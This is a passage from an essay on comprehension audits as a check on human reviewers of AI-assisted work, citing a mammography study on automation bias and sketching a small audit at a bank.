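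The most basic objection is that people may not need to understand the work if other AI systems can check it. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has yet shown such checks to be adequate, and that human understanding should remain a requirement until there is strong evidence that a system is safe without it. This burden of proof is sensible, but it doesn't show that understanding prevents errors. The very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment knew their subject well and would probably have passed an oral examination on it, yet they misread more than half of the images when the suggestion was wrong.

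No one has tried comprehension audits in practice, and Bodkin and colleagues describe the grading criteria as immature. They propose starting with a pilot at a leading AI company, where a failure would have no binding consequences for the company's releases.

The bank could try a much smaller version. The auditor picks a file that the reviewer confirmed that morning, removes his note and asks him what the 23% measures, which documents he relied on and what would have changed his mind. He may sincerely give reasons that occurred to him only when she asked, so she should compare his answers with the log of the pages he opened. If he explains how he weighed the employer's letter but the log shows that he never opened it, she has found a discrepancy that she would have missed with only the interview or the word "confirmed".
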